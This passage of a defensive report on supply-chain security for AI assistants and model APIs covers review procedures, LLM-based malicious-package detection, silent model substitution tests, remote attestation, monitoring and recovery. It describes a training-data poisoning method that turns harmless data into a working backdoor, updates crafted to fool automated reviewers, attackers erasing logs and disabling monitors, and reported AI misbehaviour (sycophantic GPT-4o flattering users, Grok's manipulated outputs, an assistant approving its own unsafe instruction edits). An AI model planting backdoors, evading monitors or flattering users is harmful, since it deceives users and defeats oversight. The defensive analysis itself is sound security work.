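Tying a package to its source helps only if somebody has reviewed the source. For each update, Imtiaz and Williams also traced the changed lines to the repository and looked for signs that someone other than the author had reviewed them. In the median update, only 27.2% of the changed code had been reviewed. Developers had fully reviewed 11.0% of updates and had reviewed none of the changed code in another 36.5%.

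The npm median was 5.9%. The true figure may be higher, because some of the better-run projects publish generated code, which the researchers couldn't trace. In other respects the method was lenient, since it counted a change as reviewed if one person wrote it and another accepted it, even if the second person hadn't read it.

The data come from 2021, before AI assistants wrote much code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides newer figures for open-source projects run by AI developers and other large organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by 183%. People continued to review about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but reviewers' comments per line of code fell by roughly half. The more likely explanation is that reviewers had more to read and read it less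 closely, although cleaner code might need fewer comments.

### Diff-based justification

Reviewers can save attention by making the proposer do more of the work. *Diff-based justification* is a procedure in which the proposer has to account for every change:

1. The reviewer's software lists all the differences between the installed version and the new one, including dependencies, scripts, permissions and written instructions.
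2. The proposer gives a reason for each changed part and names a source for it, such as a bug report, a reviewed code change or a decision by the project's owner.
3. The reviewer opens each source and checks that it supports the whole change.
4. The reviewer refuses any part that has no reason or source, or that goes further than its source supports. If the parts can't be separated, the reviewer refuses the update.

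Cline's extra line would have failed at step 2, because no reviewed code change contained it. The XZ test files appeared to have a purpose, but Freund noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used them, so they would have failed at step 3 if anyone had checked.

Suppose a colleague proposes this six-line change to the instruction file for an online shop's project:

```
- Run the tests with `npm test`.
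+ Run the tests with `npm run test:unit`.
- Write dates as DD/MM/YYYY.
+ Write dates as YYYY-MM-DD.
+ Use British spelling in text for customers.
+ If a tool or package is missing, set it up and carry on.
```

The reviewer treats each replaced line and its replacement as one change, which leaves four to check.

| Change | Stated reason | Source | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | The old command no longer exists | The reviewed code change that renamed it | Accept |
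| Date format | The database uses the new format | The database's documentation | Accept |
| British spelling | "Customers prefer it" | None | Refuse until somebody confirms it |
| Missing tools | Tests failed on a new laptop | A bug report about one missing package | Refuse, because the line is too broad |

The line about missing tools is broader than the bug report behind it, though it sounds like a way to save time. The report is genuine but concerns one package, `date-tools`, while the new line covers any software from anywhere and tells the assistant not to stop. If a malicious web page recommended a package during a later task, the assistant could treat this line as permission to install it. The user could still refuse if the harness asks before every installation. For users who have switched such prompts off, the line weakens the assistant's own caution, which may be the only obstacle.

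The reviewer could suggest a narrower instruction: "If a package is missing, run `npm ci`." That command installs only the versions recorded in the project's lockfile, which is enough to fix the laptop.

Reviewers have reason to refuse the spelling rule even though it can hardly hurt anyone. If they approve whatever looks harmless, the procedure again depends on their ability to recognise harm, and the line about missing tools also looked harmless. After the refusal, the colleague only has to send one message to whoever looks after the customers.

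Requiring a sourced reason for every changed line suits instruction files, settings and small releases. Nobody will do this for 5,000 lines of code, so the proposer of a large update would have to match groups of lines to code changes that other people have already reviewed. A dishonest publisher can also invent a reason and write a bug report to support it. A source is therefore most useful when someone else wrote it or when the reviewer can test its claim, for instance by running the old command and seeing it fail.

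### Assistants that propose changes to their own instructions

The colleague in this example could be the assistant itself. Coding assistants can edit instruction files, and this is often useful. An assistant that keeps running an outdated test command can propose the correction.

The assistant could also propose the line about missing tools with no attacker involved, because questions about installations had slowed down earlier tasks, or it might have read a hostile document that recommended the line. An assistant that approves its own proposal will probably repeat the mistake, because whatever made the line seem sensible when the assistant wrote it is still there when the assistant checks it. Once the line is in the file, it affects every later session, including those in which the assistant proposes further changes.

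The assistant that proposes a change therefore must not be the one to approve it. It can write its proposal in a separate file, without permission to change the live instructions, and a person can then compare the two. The assistant should also be unable to edit the list of changes that need approval. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer, since it will tend to make the same mistakes. Imtiaz and Williams followed a similar rule when they measured code review. If an automated account had proposed a change, they counted it as reviewed only if a person had accepted it.

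### Language models as reviewers

Models can still help with other people's updates, because they can read far more diffs than any human team. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025) gave three models the differences between consecutive package versions and asked whether each update was malicious. To shorten the input, their software first removed comments, as well as code that had only been moved or had its variables renamed. This made the input 95% smaller on average than the whole package.

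| Model | Malicious samples found, out of 209 | False alarms, out of 2,000 ordinary updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 209 | 8 (0.4%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 209 | 16 (0.8%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 209 | 75 (3.8%) |

The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because 163 of the 209 samples were copies of well-known packages with similar mining programs added, apparently all from one campaign. The other 46 were real malicious updates from public collections, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them. All three models are now old, though, and current ones would presumably do better on the same test.

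The researchers also ran GPT-4o on new updates to popular packages for almost three months. It flagged seven out of 7,661, and none proved clearly malicious. To save money, the researchers had skipped packages with few downloads and updates that changed no code or scripts. Those shortcuts could have hidden the axios attack, because the malicious dependency was less than a day old, so it would have had few downloads, and axios's own source code had not changed.

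*How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026) describes how a tool built in an afternoon at the software company Elastic caught that attack. The tool downloaded each new release of the 15,000 most popular npm and PyPI packages, compared it with the previous release and asked a model whether the changes looked malicious. Three days later, it flagged axios. It had raised no false alarms until then, but three days is a short trial, and Desimone had told the model to report only attacks it was highly confident about.

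Giving the reviewer more context seems to help a great deal. In *From single pull requests to full software packages*, Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe a two-stage system at the monitoring company Datadog. A cheap model reads every change, and a stronger one investigates anything suspicious, for example by checking the author's history. The second stage cut false alarms from 17 to none on 690 test diffs. The system detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages in a separate collection. Datadog sells security products and chose its own test data, so other users might see somewhat worse results.

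Guo and colleagues found an even larger effect when they compared 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious npm packages and 7,288 harmless ones. Two of the detectors used the same model, but the one that looked up reports of known malware before deciding found 49 percentage points more of the malicious packages. Across all the detectors, the share found ranged from 44% to 99%. Tools that examine only program code could not detect about 21% of the malware, because it was in other files, as Cline's extra line was.

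How many false alarms are acceptable depends on who has to investigate them. npm receives about 674,000 updates a month, according to an estimate that Wyss and colleagues cite. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, its staff would have to investigate about 2,700 harmless updates a month, or 90 a day. At the same rate, a developer who installs 200 updates a month would get less than one false alarm a month. A company can therefore use a more sensitive detector than a registry can. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial in which a software company monitored 1,596 packages with a detector set to allow a 10% false-alarm rate. Its staff had only 1.24 false alarms a day to check.

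An automated reviewer can also reject a malicious update for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) distinguishes between rejecting a malicious change and identifying what is wrong with it. If the reviewer rejects an update because of an unrelated weakness, the attacker can fix that weakness and resubmit the update. The reviewer should therefore have to name the lines it objects to, so that a person can check them.

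### Updates written to influence the reviewer

A model that reviews an update also reads any text the attacker has put in it. Wyss and colleagues added text telling the model to call the update harmless, but all three models treated this as a sign of malice. The researchers got past every model they tested when they spread the harmful code through a large update and lightly disguised it. Attackers can run the same experiments in private until they find an update that gets through.

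Harnesses can limit the damage by giving an automated reviewer as little power as possible. Unlike the model that sorted Cline's bug reports, Desimone's reviewer could only read the diff, and the tool never installed the packages it examined. An attacker who fooled it would have gained only a wrong verdict. For the same reason, a verdict of "harmless" shouldn't cancel a waiting period or any other check.

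### Changes that a diff cannot explain

Some updates are too large to review properly. In the three-month trial, 2.6% of the updates to popular packages were too long for GPT-4o to read at once, even after shortening. Datadog's system gives the model an outline of a large package and lets it open individual files. This avoids the size limit, but the model can overlook a malicious file. Attackers can make an update large on purpose, so it is reasonable to refuse an update if its size is unexplained.

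With compressed files, an ordinary diff shows only that the file has changed. The reviewer can unpack some of them first, but this isn't always enough. Jia Tan had also disguised the contents of the XZ test files.

A diff also can't show anything that the software downloads after installation. The axios malware came from the attacker's server, and the script that fetched it then deleted itself and replaced the dependency's `package.json` with a clean copy, so anyone who inspected the installed files afterwards would have found no trace of the script. Reviewers should therefore compare packages as they come from the registry, before running them. They can also refuse any new line that fetches something without fixing its version or hash. That rule would have caught Cline's `openclaw@latest`, and also the axios script if the reviewer had opened the new dependency and managed to decode its disguised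 commands.

Model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, are the hardest part of an update to review. A large model has billions of them, and further training can change nearly all of them slightly. No reviewer reading a diff of two versions could tell why any one of them had changed. A content hash can show that the weights have changed, but reviewers have to test the model's behaviour to find out what the change does.

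## Changes to models and system prompts on the provider's servers

Users of Claude, ChatGPT and most other assistants can't compare hashes of the model's weights, because the model and often part of its system prompt stay on the provider's servers. Between two requests, the provider could retrain the model, compress it to save money or add a sentence to its instructions, and no file on the user's machine would change.

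### Requesting a dated version

Developers who call a model from their own programs can often request a dated version, such as OpenAI's `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. A general name like `gpt-4o` may point to a different model next month. A dated name works like a version pin on local software, except that developers depend on the provider to keep serving the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that users have no practical way to check whether it does.

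The researchers monitored 189 *endpoints*, each one provider's service for one model, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, all but three of which affected *open-weight* models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their weights. When asked about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the dated version above. They used a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so OpenAI may still have made small changes.

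A request that names an exact model version can still be answered by a different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company listed the change in its public changelog, but a developer who didn't read it could have missed the change.

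Using a dated model version also doesn't necessarily keep the instructions given to the model from changing. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API. The model answered correctly even though he had not supplied the date, so OpenAI was apparently adding a hidden system prompt of its own.

Users of coding assistants can see more, because the harness on their own machine sends some of the instructions. Willison intercepted the system prompt that Claude Code was sending in October 2025. A company could save this text after every update and review the diff, but the diff would not show anything the provider added on its servers.

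### Keeping a fixed set of test questions

In a *behavioural regression test*, a developer asks the model the same questions before and after a change and compares the answers. With dated versions, the developer can test the new model while the old one is still available, and switch only if the results are acceptable.

The questions should come from the developer's own work. A team that uses an assistant to review code could collect 100 past reviews with known mistakes, some of them in third-party code. If the assistant stopped reporting security problems in third-party code, as in the earlier example of a changed skill, its score on those reviews would fall.

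Small differences in the score may be due to luck. Suppose the old version gets 90 of 100 questions right and the new one gets 84. Nine answers went from right to wrong, and three went from wrong to right. If neither version were better, each of those 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and at least nine would be for the worse about 7% of the time. With 200 questions, 18 changes for the worse and six for the better, the chance of a result at least that bad falls to about 1%. The team should also ask each question several times, since models often give different answers to the same question.

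Running large tests continuously is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Testing only before a planned switch is much cheaper, but it won't catch the provider's unannounced changes.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it also answers posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

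VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that somebody made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, but didn't identify them or explain how they did it.

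Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an earlier unauthorised change for a brief episode of censorship in February. An employee had made that change to the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, according to a post by xAI's Igor Babuschkin that Willison quotes.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

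xAI only partly kept the first promise. On 7 July, an update added a set of old instructions to Grok, which then posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. In an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed several lines, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line had never appeared in the prompts xAI had published on GitHub, so anyone reviewing them there had been reading an incomplete copy.

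Later accounts conflict on whether xAI publishes its system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) reports that xAI regularly publishes their full text, but in April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the system prompts of its chat products. xAI may have stopped updating its published prompts in between, or Willison may not have counted them.

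The monitoring promise also seems to have achieved little by July. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time. A team on duty all night should probably have switched it off sooner. Nobody outside xAI can check whether it kept its promise about reviews. The July update doesn't show that xAI broke that promise, because the company blamed outdated code, not an employee acting alone.

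Published prompts are still useful. Willison arranged Anthropic's published prompts as a series of files so that he could see what had changed between two versions of Claude. But users have to trust that the server uses the published text. Anthropic's published prompts also apply to its website and mobile apps, not to requests from other companies' programs.

### The approved GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were geared too much towards pleasing users. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

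The update went through OpenAI's review process before release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

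None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects that together they weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

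OpenAI noticed the problem within days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The system prompt was the fastest part to repair because changing a few sentences doesn't require retraining, which is also why it was easy to misuse at xAI.

Stricter enforcement of approvals could have stopped the change to Grok in May, but it would have let the GPT-4o update through. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it will block a release over bad behaviour even when other results look good. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Developers who had pinned a dated version could have kept using the old model, but people using the ChatGPT app had to wait for OpenAI to restore it.

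### Detecting a change from samples of output

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change that the provider hasn't announced. Because the same model often words its answers to the same prompt differently, they have to collect several samples before and after a suspected change and test whether the two groups differ more than chance would explain.

Some providers reveal how likely the model was to begin its answer with each of several words. Even with an identical question, these probabilities vary slightly, partly because the server processes other people's requests at the same time. Suppose a tester asks the same question four times in March and four times in April, and gets these probabilities for the first word "Yes":

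| Month | Probability of "Yes" in each sample | Average |
|---|---|---|
| March | 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% | 61.5% |
| April | 64%, 65%, 66%, 67% | 65.5% |

The averages differ by four percentage points. To check whether this could be luck, the tester uses a *permutation test*, which divides the eight numbers into two groups of four in every possible way, regardless of month. Only two of the 70 divisions (the real division and the same division with the groups swapped) give a difference of four points or more. If the model hadn't changed, a difference this large would therefore occur only about 3% of the time.

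Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use the same test with the logarithms of the probabilities. They compare many words at once by averaging the differences:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here a₁ is the first word's average log probability before the suspected change, b₁ is its average afterwards, and n is the number of words.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five small models. When comparing a changed model with an unchanged one, the test scored the changed one higher 91.5% of the time. It needed only the input "x" and one token (a word or part of a word) of output. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities.

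For the other endpoints, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for questions on which the model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a tiny change to the model is likely to shift that split. Suppose a model answers "red" or "blue" equally often, and three new samples all say "red". This is weak evidence of a change, since an unchanged model would give three identical answers 25% of the time. But the chance of an unchanged model doing so on all of five such questions is only about 0.1% (0.25⁵).

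They monitored 53 endpoints in this way for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes, the redirected Mistral model. Most of the others have no public explanation.

A change in the output could come from an attack, a security fix or new hardware, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. The test could still help detect a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Retraining a model to add a backdoor often slightly changes its answers to unrelated questions too, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could notice the change and ask the provider about it. But an insider who sent the altered model to only one customer would probably escape notice unless that customer was running the test.

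### Detecting a cheaper substitute

Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and a dishonest company could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. A tester can check for this without an earlier sample from the provider by running the original model and comparing its outputs with the provider's.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs only the text of the answers. The tester counts the positions at which two answers to the same question have the same token. The distance between the two models is

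D = (average matches within the original's answers) + (average matches within the provider's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

If two answers from the original model match in 12 places on average, two answers from the provider match in 14, and one answer from each match in 9, then D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If both groups of answers came from the same model, D would be close to zero. A permutation test checks whether a D of 8 could be due to chance. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models failed this test.

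A failed test doesn't prove cheating, because honest providers run models with different software and settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences even at a reputable provider. It also found that the test usually missed compressed versions of smaller models.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish model substitution from legitimate differences in a provider's settings. Those settings usually make all the answers a little more or less predictable, whereas an occasional substitute model produces a few answers that the original model would have been very unlikely to write. The method adjusts for the overall shift, then counts the answers that still look very unusual and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would produce.

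The test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. The next table shows how often it detected a provider that secretly answered 10% of requests for Qwen3.8-27B with another model. The tester sent 200 ordinary requests, so about 20 answers came from the substitute.

| Substitute | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% |
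| Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% |

The last two rows involve the same model from different hosts, so the result depends on both which model is substituted and how a company runs it. When the researchers adjusted two older tests for the same range of honest settings, the tests almost never detected a 10% substitution in shorter answers.

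A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Testers should therefore use questions that look like normal traffic. For assistants, they can also compare which tools the model chooses, as *AgentProv* (2026) does.

Outsiders can't use these comparisons to check Claude or GPT directly, because they don't have the weights to run a trusted copy. They can only compare the model's current answers with its earlier ones, so they won't detect an alteration made before they started testing.

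### Proof of which software a server runs

A server can also give a user's device evidence before the device sends any data. Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Apple lists the hashes of each software release for its servers in a public transparency log.
2. When a server starts, its security hardware records the hashes of the software it loads.
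3. The hardware signs this record with a key that can't be copied out of it.
4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the log.
5. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.

Before sending a request to one of Apple's servers, the user's device checks the hashes of the server's software against a public log, a process called *remote attestation*. If an insider loaded altered software onto a server without listing it in the log, the hashes would not match and the device would refuse to send the request. Apple also publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it. Users still have to trust Apple's hardware and the program on their own device that does the checking.

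Attestation would help against a change like the one to Grok only if the hashes covered the system prompt. If the server fetched the prompt from a database after starting, an employee could edit it and every hash would still match. Providers could fix this by including prompts in each release, but they would lose some of the speed that helped OpenAI in April 2025.

Attestation also can't show how a model behaves. The sycophantic GPT-4o was an approved release, so it would have passed.

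Researchers have also developed ways to prove that an answer came from a particular model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one method takes several minutes per proof for a fairly small model, which is too slow for conversation. A faster method exists but, like attestation, works only if the provider cooperates.

### Training data as a dependency

A provider that checks its servers carefully can still install a harmful model if somebody has tampered with the training data. Like a software dependency, this data often comes from outsiders and affects everything built with it. Developers can record its source and hash, and review additions before using them. But training mixes the effects of all the data into the same weights, whereas a program usually keeps its dependencies in separate files.

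Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* why this makes review difficult. They instructed a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German.

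Next, they added 100,000 harmless lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Adding the harmless data had turned the first dataset into a working backdoor. Using 20 times as many of Michael's lists, with no harmless ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

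The name and the number task always appear together in Michael's lists. The researchers suggest that training on these lists alone links German mainly to the task, which ordinary questions don't contain. The harmless lists have the same task without the tendency towards German, so including them would lead training to link German to the name instead.

They express this with a simple model, in which L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1:

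L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name, respectively. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at about 3%. These values are close to the experiment's results, but this is not strong evidence for the explanation because the researchers chose the constants themselves.

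A similar effect occurred with more worrying behaviour. The researchers used examples of an assistant cheating on small tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the prompt included that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples showed cheating and the rest were normal answers, the rate rose to 15.7%. Without the instruction, the rate stayed near its original level.

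Suppose a company adds Michael's lists to its training data in March and the harmless lists in May, and tests each addition separately. Both would pass, but the model trained on everything would have the backdoor. The company should therefore test the whole mixture after every addition, and approve a complete list of datasets and their hashes, like a lockfile, instead of approving each dataset permanently. Even then, the testers would find the backdoor only if they mentioned Michael in a question.

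An attacker may not need to supply the harmless half, because a company's existing data could already include similar examples. The attack can also work with few poisoned examples. In this experiment, about 500 poisoned lists were enough when mixed with 100,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of several sizes, however much clean data was mixed in.

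The new results come from small models and data that the researchers designed for the purpose. They have not tested the effect in larger models with full retraining, or in initial training on huge amounts of text, so it may be weaker there. As a precaution, they suggest removing features that identify where data came from, such as a supplier's tags or unusual templates, before mixing it with other data. They haven't tested this as a defence, but when they removed the names from the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

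## Monitoring the update process and recovering from a bad update

Some harmful updates will get past every check made before installation. Scanners missed almost half of the malicious plugins in the hook experiment, and a tester can't find a model's backdoor without trying the right trigger. Publishers and users therefore also need to notice a bad update quickly and know how to undo it.

### Signals of a bad update

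| Signal | What it may reveal | Recorded example | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A release with no matching source change | Somebody bypassed the normal release process or altered the package | Cline 2.3.0, XZ Utils 5.6.0 | Before installation |
| A new publishing account | A stolen password or token | Cline 2.3.0 | Before installation |
| A missing attestation | An upload from outside the usual build process | Cline 2.3.0 | Before installation |
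| An unexpected install script | Code that runs as soon as the package arrives | Cline 2.3.0, Tensorlake 0.5.144 | Before installation |
| A changed server address | A new operator, or a takeover | 370 servers in the MCP registry, with no confirmed attack | Before the next connection |
| New network connections | Data leaving the machine, or remote control | The tampered Claude Code extension | Only after installation |
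| New startup files or login keys | Software meant to outlast the update | The same extension, Microsoft's agent-framework | Usually only after installation |

Cline's bad release triggered four of these signals at once. The account that published it had not published the earlier releases. According to Likhith, it was Cline's own organisation account, so a monitor that checked releases against a list of authorised accounts would have accepted it. Comparing each release with how the project normally publishes is a better check. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), likewise advised users to watch for the "sudden absence" of attestations.

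The Tensorlake attack would have passed the first three checks in the table, because the malicious files were in the project's real source code and its usual workflow published them. Only the install script stood out. But according to The Hacker News, the first malicious change was made to the source code at 1:20 a.m. UTC on 7 October, a day before the release. If the maintainers had received an alert for every change to the main branch, the person whose name was on this one could have said, before any user was at risk, that they hadn't made it.

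A developer who watches only what a package itself does may miss signs of a malicious update. On 17 November 2026, somebody published malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python package for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) explains that installing one added a startup file, which Python runs every time it starts. The password stealer therefore ran even if no program ever used agent-framework.

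New network connections are hard to interpret on a developer's machine because an assistant contacts many outside services in normal use. They are more informative on a build machine, which runs much the same job every night. After an earlier attack on Nx's packages, StepSecurity's monitoring tool flagged unusual connections in the builds of Backstage, an open-source project.

Most signals also have innocent causes. A project may gain a new maintainer or need an install script. Suppose 2% of ordinary updates come from a new account and 2% add an install script, independently. A company that installs 200 updates a month would get about four false alarms a month from each signal, but about one a year if it required both. Requiring both would miss Tensorlake, though. A reasonable compromise is to delay an update that triggers one signal and have a person examine any update that triggers two.

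### Who noticed recent attacks, and how quickly

| Attack | Who noticed | Time until somebody noticed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console | A maintainer, from a routine email | About 7 minutes | 18 and 36 minutes |
| Cline 2.3.0 | StepSecurity's automated monitor | 14 minutes | About 8 hours |
| Four SAP packages, April 2026 | StepSecurity's automated tools | "Within minutes" | No published figure |
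| Microsoft's agent-framework | No published account | Less than an hour | Less than an hour |
| Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace | No clear account | About 11 hours | About 11 hours |
| Fake Paperclip skills | Zenity Labs, by chance | About 3 weeks | 22 days |

The SAP figure comes from Kurmi, who works at StepSecurity. Kurmi (2026) reports in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* that the company's AI package reviewer also detected the malicious TanStack releases in May. In the Tensorlake case, Socket published *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) at 2:54 a.m. UTC on 8 October, about 25.5 hours after the first malicious change to the source.

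Automated monitoring of the large package registries seems to work well, although security companies have more reason to publicise the attacks they caught in minutes than those they missed. The agent-framework versions were gone within an hour, and other people reported one of the Paperclip attacker's malicious PyPI packages just as fast. The record for extension and skill marketplaces is more mixed. A maintainer noticed the Nx Console release within minutes, but only because of a routine email. The tampered Claude Code extension stayed up for about 11 hours, and the fake Paperclip skills for 22 days.

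Quick detection helps only if someone acts on it. StepSecurity flagged Cline's release at 3:40 a.m. California time, but the release stayed current for another 7 hours and 43 minutes, about 97% of its exposure window. A project with many users needs someone who can be woken up and has permission to withdraw a release, or an agreement that lets the registry suspend it until a maintainer replies.

### Protecting the pin list and the monitor

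The list of trusted sources, the approval rules and the monitor's settings are usually ordinary files, so an update might change them. Suppose a company keeps a pin list for its assistant's plugins and has approved version 3.2.0 of an invented plugin, `meeting-notes`. The package contains a new copy of the pin list, with this simplified diff:

```
  meeting-notes
-   source: plugins.example.com
+   source: any
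-   version: 3.2.0
+   version: latest
-   sha256: 7c1e90ab...
```

The release notes call this "simpler update settings". If the pin list is in a folder where the updater may write, the attack works as follows:

1. The updater compares version 3.2.0 with the current pin list. The source, version and hash all match, so it continues.
2. It copies the plugin's files into place and overwrites the pin list.
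3. The next day, the attacker puts version 3.2.1 on another website, with a password stealer inside.
4. The updater consults the new list, which accepts any version from any source, and installs it.

A malware scanner would find no harmful code in version 3.2.0. By approving that version, the company unknowingly gave up control over all later ones.

A safer updater unpacks the plugin in a temporary folder and rejects any file that doesn't belong in a plugin. In case that check fails, it also runs under an account that can read the pin list but not change it. A publisher that wants different pin settings has to request them separately, and the old list stays in force until two people have approved the change. The Update Framework similarly requires any change of keys to be signed with enough of the old keys.

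The company needs two approvals only for edits that weaken the pin list, such as adding a source or removing a hash. Replacing one exact version and hash with another can follow the normal procedure. The list changes whenever the company accepts an update, so requiring two approvals for every edit would be tiresome.

File permissions matter because a malicious update can also edit settings once it is running. If only an administrator could edit the pin list, it would have the same protection as the login service that the tampered Claude Code extension tried to turn on, mostly without success.

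The person or program that publishes updates should not have the credentials for changing the rules or switching off the monitor. Credentials that seem separate can give the same access. In *Clinejection*, Khan (writing as adnanthekhan, 2026) points out that Cline's credentials for nightly test versions could also publish the regular releases. Two of the marketplaces tied a credential to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and on npm the test versions and regular releases shared a package. Khan recommended publishing test versions under a different name and from a different account.

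Attackers also try to remove the evidence. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that uses stolen GitHub tokens to add a workflow to every project the tokens can reach. The workflow prints the project's secret credentials into its log. The attacker's program downloads the log and deletes the record of the run seconds later. Anyone who checked the list of runs later would find no trace of it, so a monitor has to copy such records to another system as they appear. The monitor should also send a regular "still running" message, because otherwise nobody could tell a monitor that an attacker has switched off from one that has nothing to report.

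The attackers did leave other traces. McCarthy and Ramati recovered more than 13,500 branches that the campaign had created through over 850 compromised accounts, and found that a recent GitHub control had been blocking the attack in public projects. *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) describes the control as an approval hold on malicious workflows that doesn't apply to private projects, where the attack continued to succeed. This is fairly good evidence for stricter approval of the files that control a build, because the same attack was much less successful where the hold applied.

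### How Cline's credential replacement failed

Khan reported the weakness in Cline's bug-sorting job on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. Khan sent further messages on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, including one to Cline's chief executive. The only reply was a ticket number that appeared to be automated.

In the meantime, someone seems to have gained access to Cline's build system. Khan regularly checked Cline's public build records and noticed that several nightly release jobs had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the pattern of a known tool that Khan had written for tampering with a project's shared build storage. Khan couldn't tell whether an attacker or another researcher was responsible. Anyone at Cline who had investigated the failures could have found the problem two weeks before the bad release.

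After Khan published the details on 9 February, Cline's staff started replacing the credentials that the job could have exposed, but they deleted the wrong npm token. They then checked their organisation's token-management page on npm, which showed no active tokens. But that page didn't list the exposed token, which still worked.

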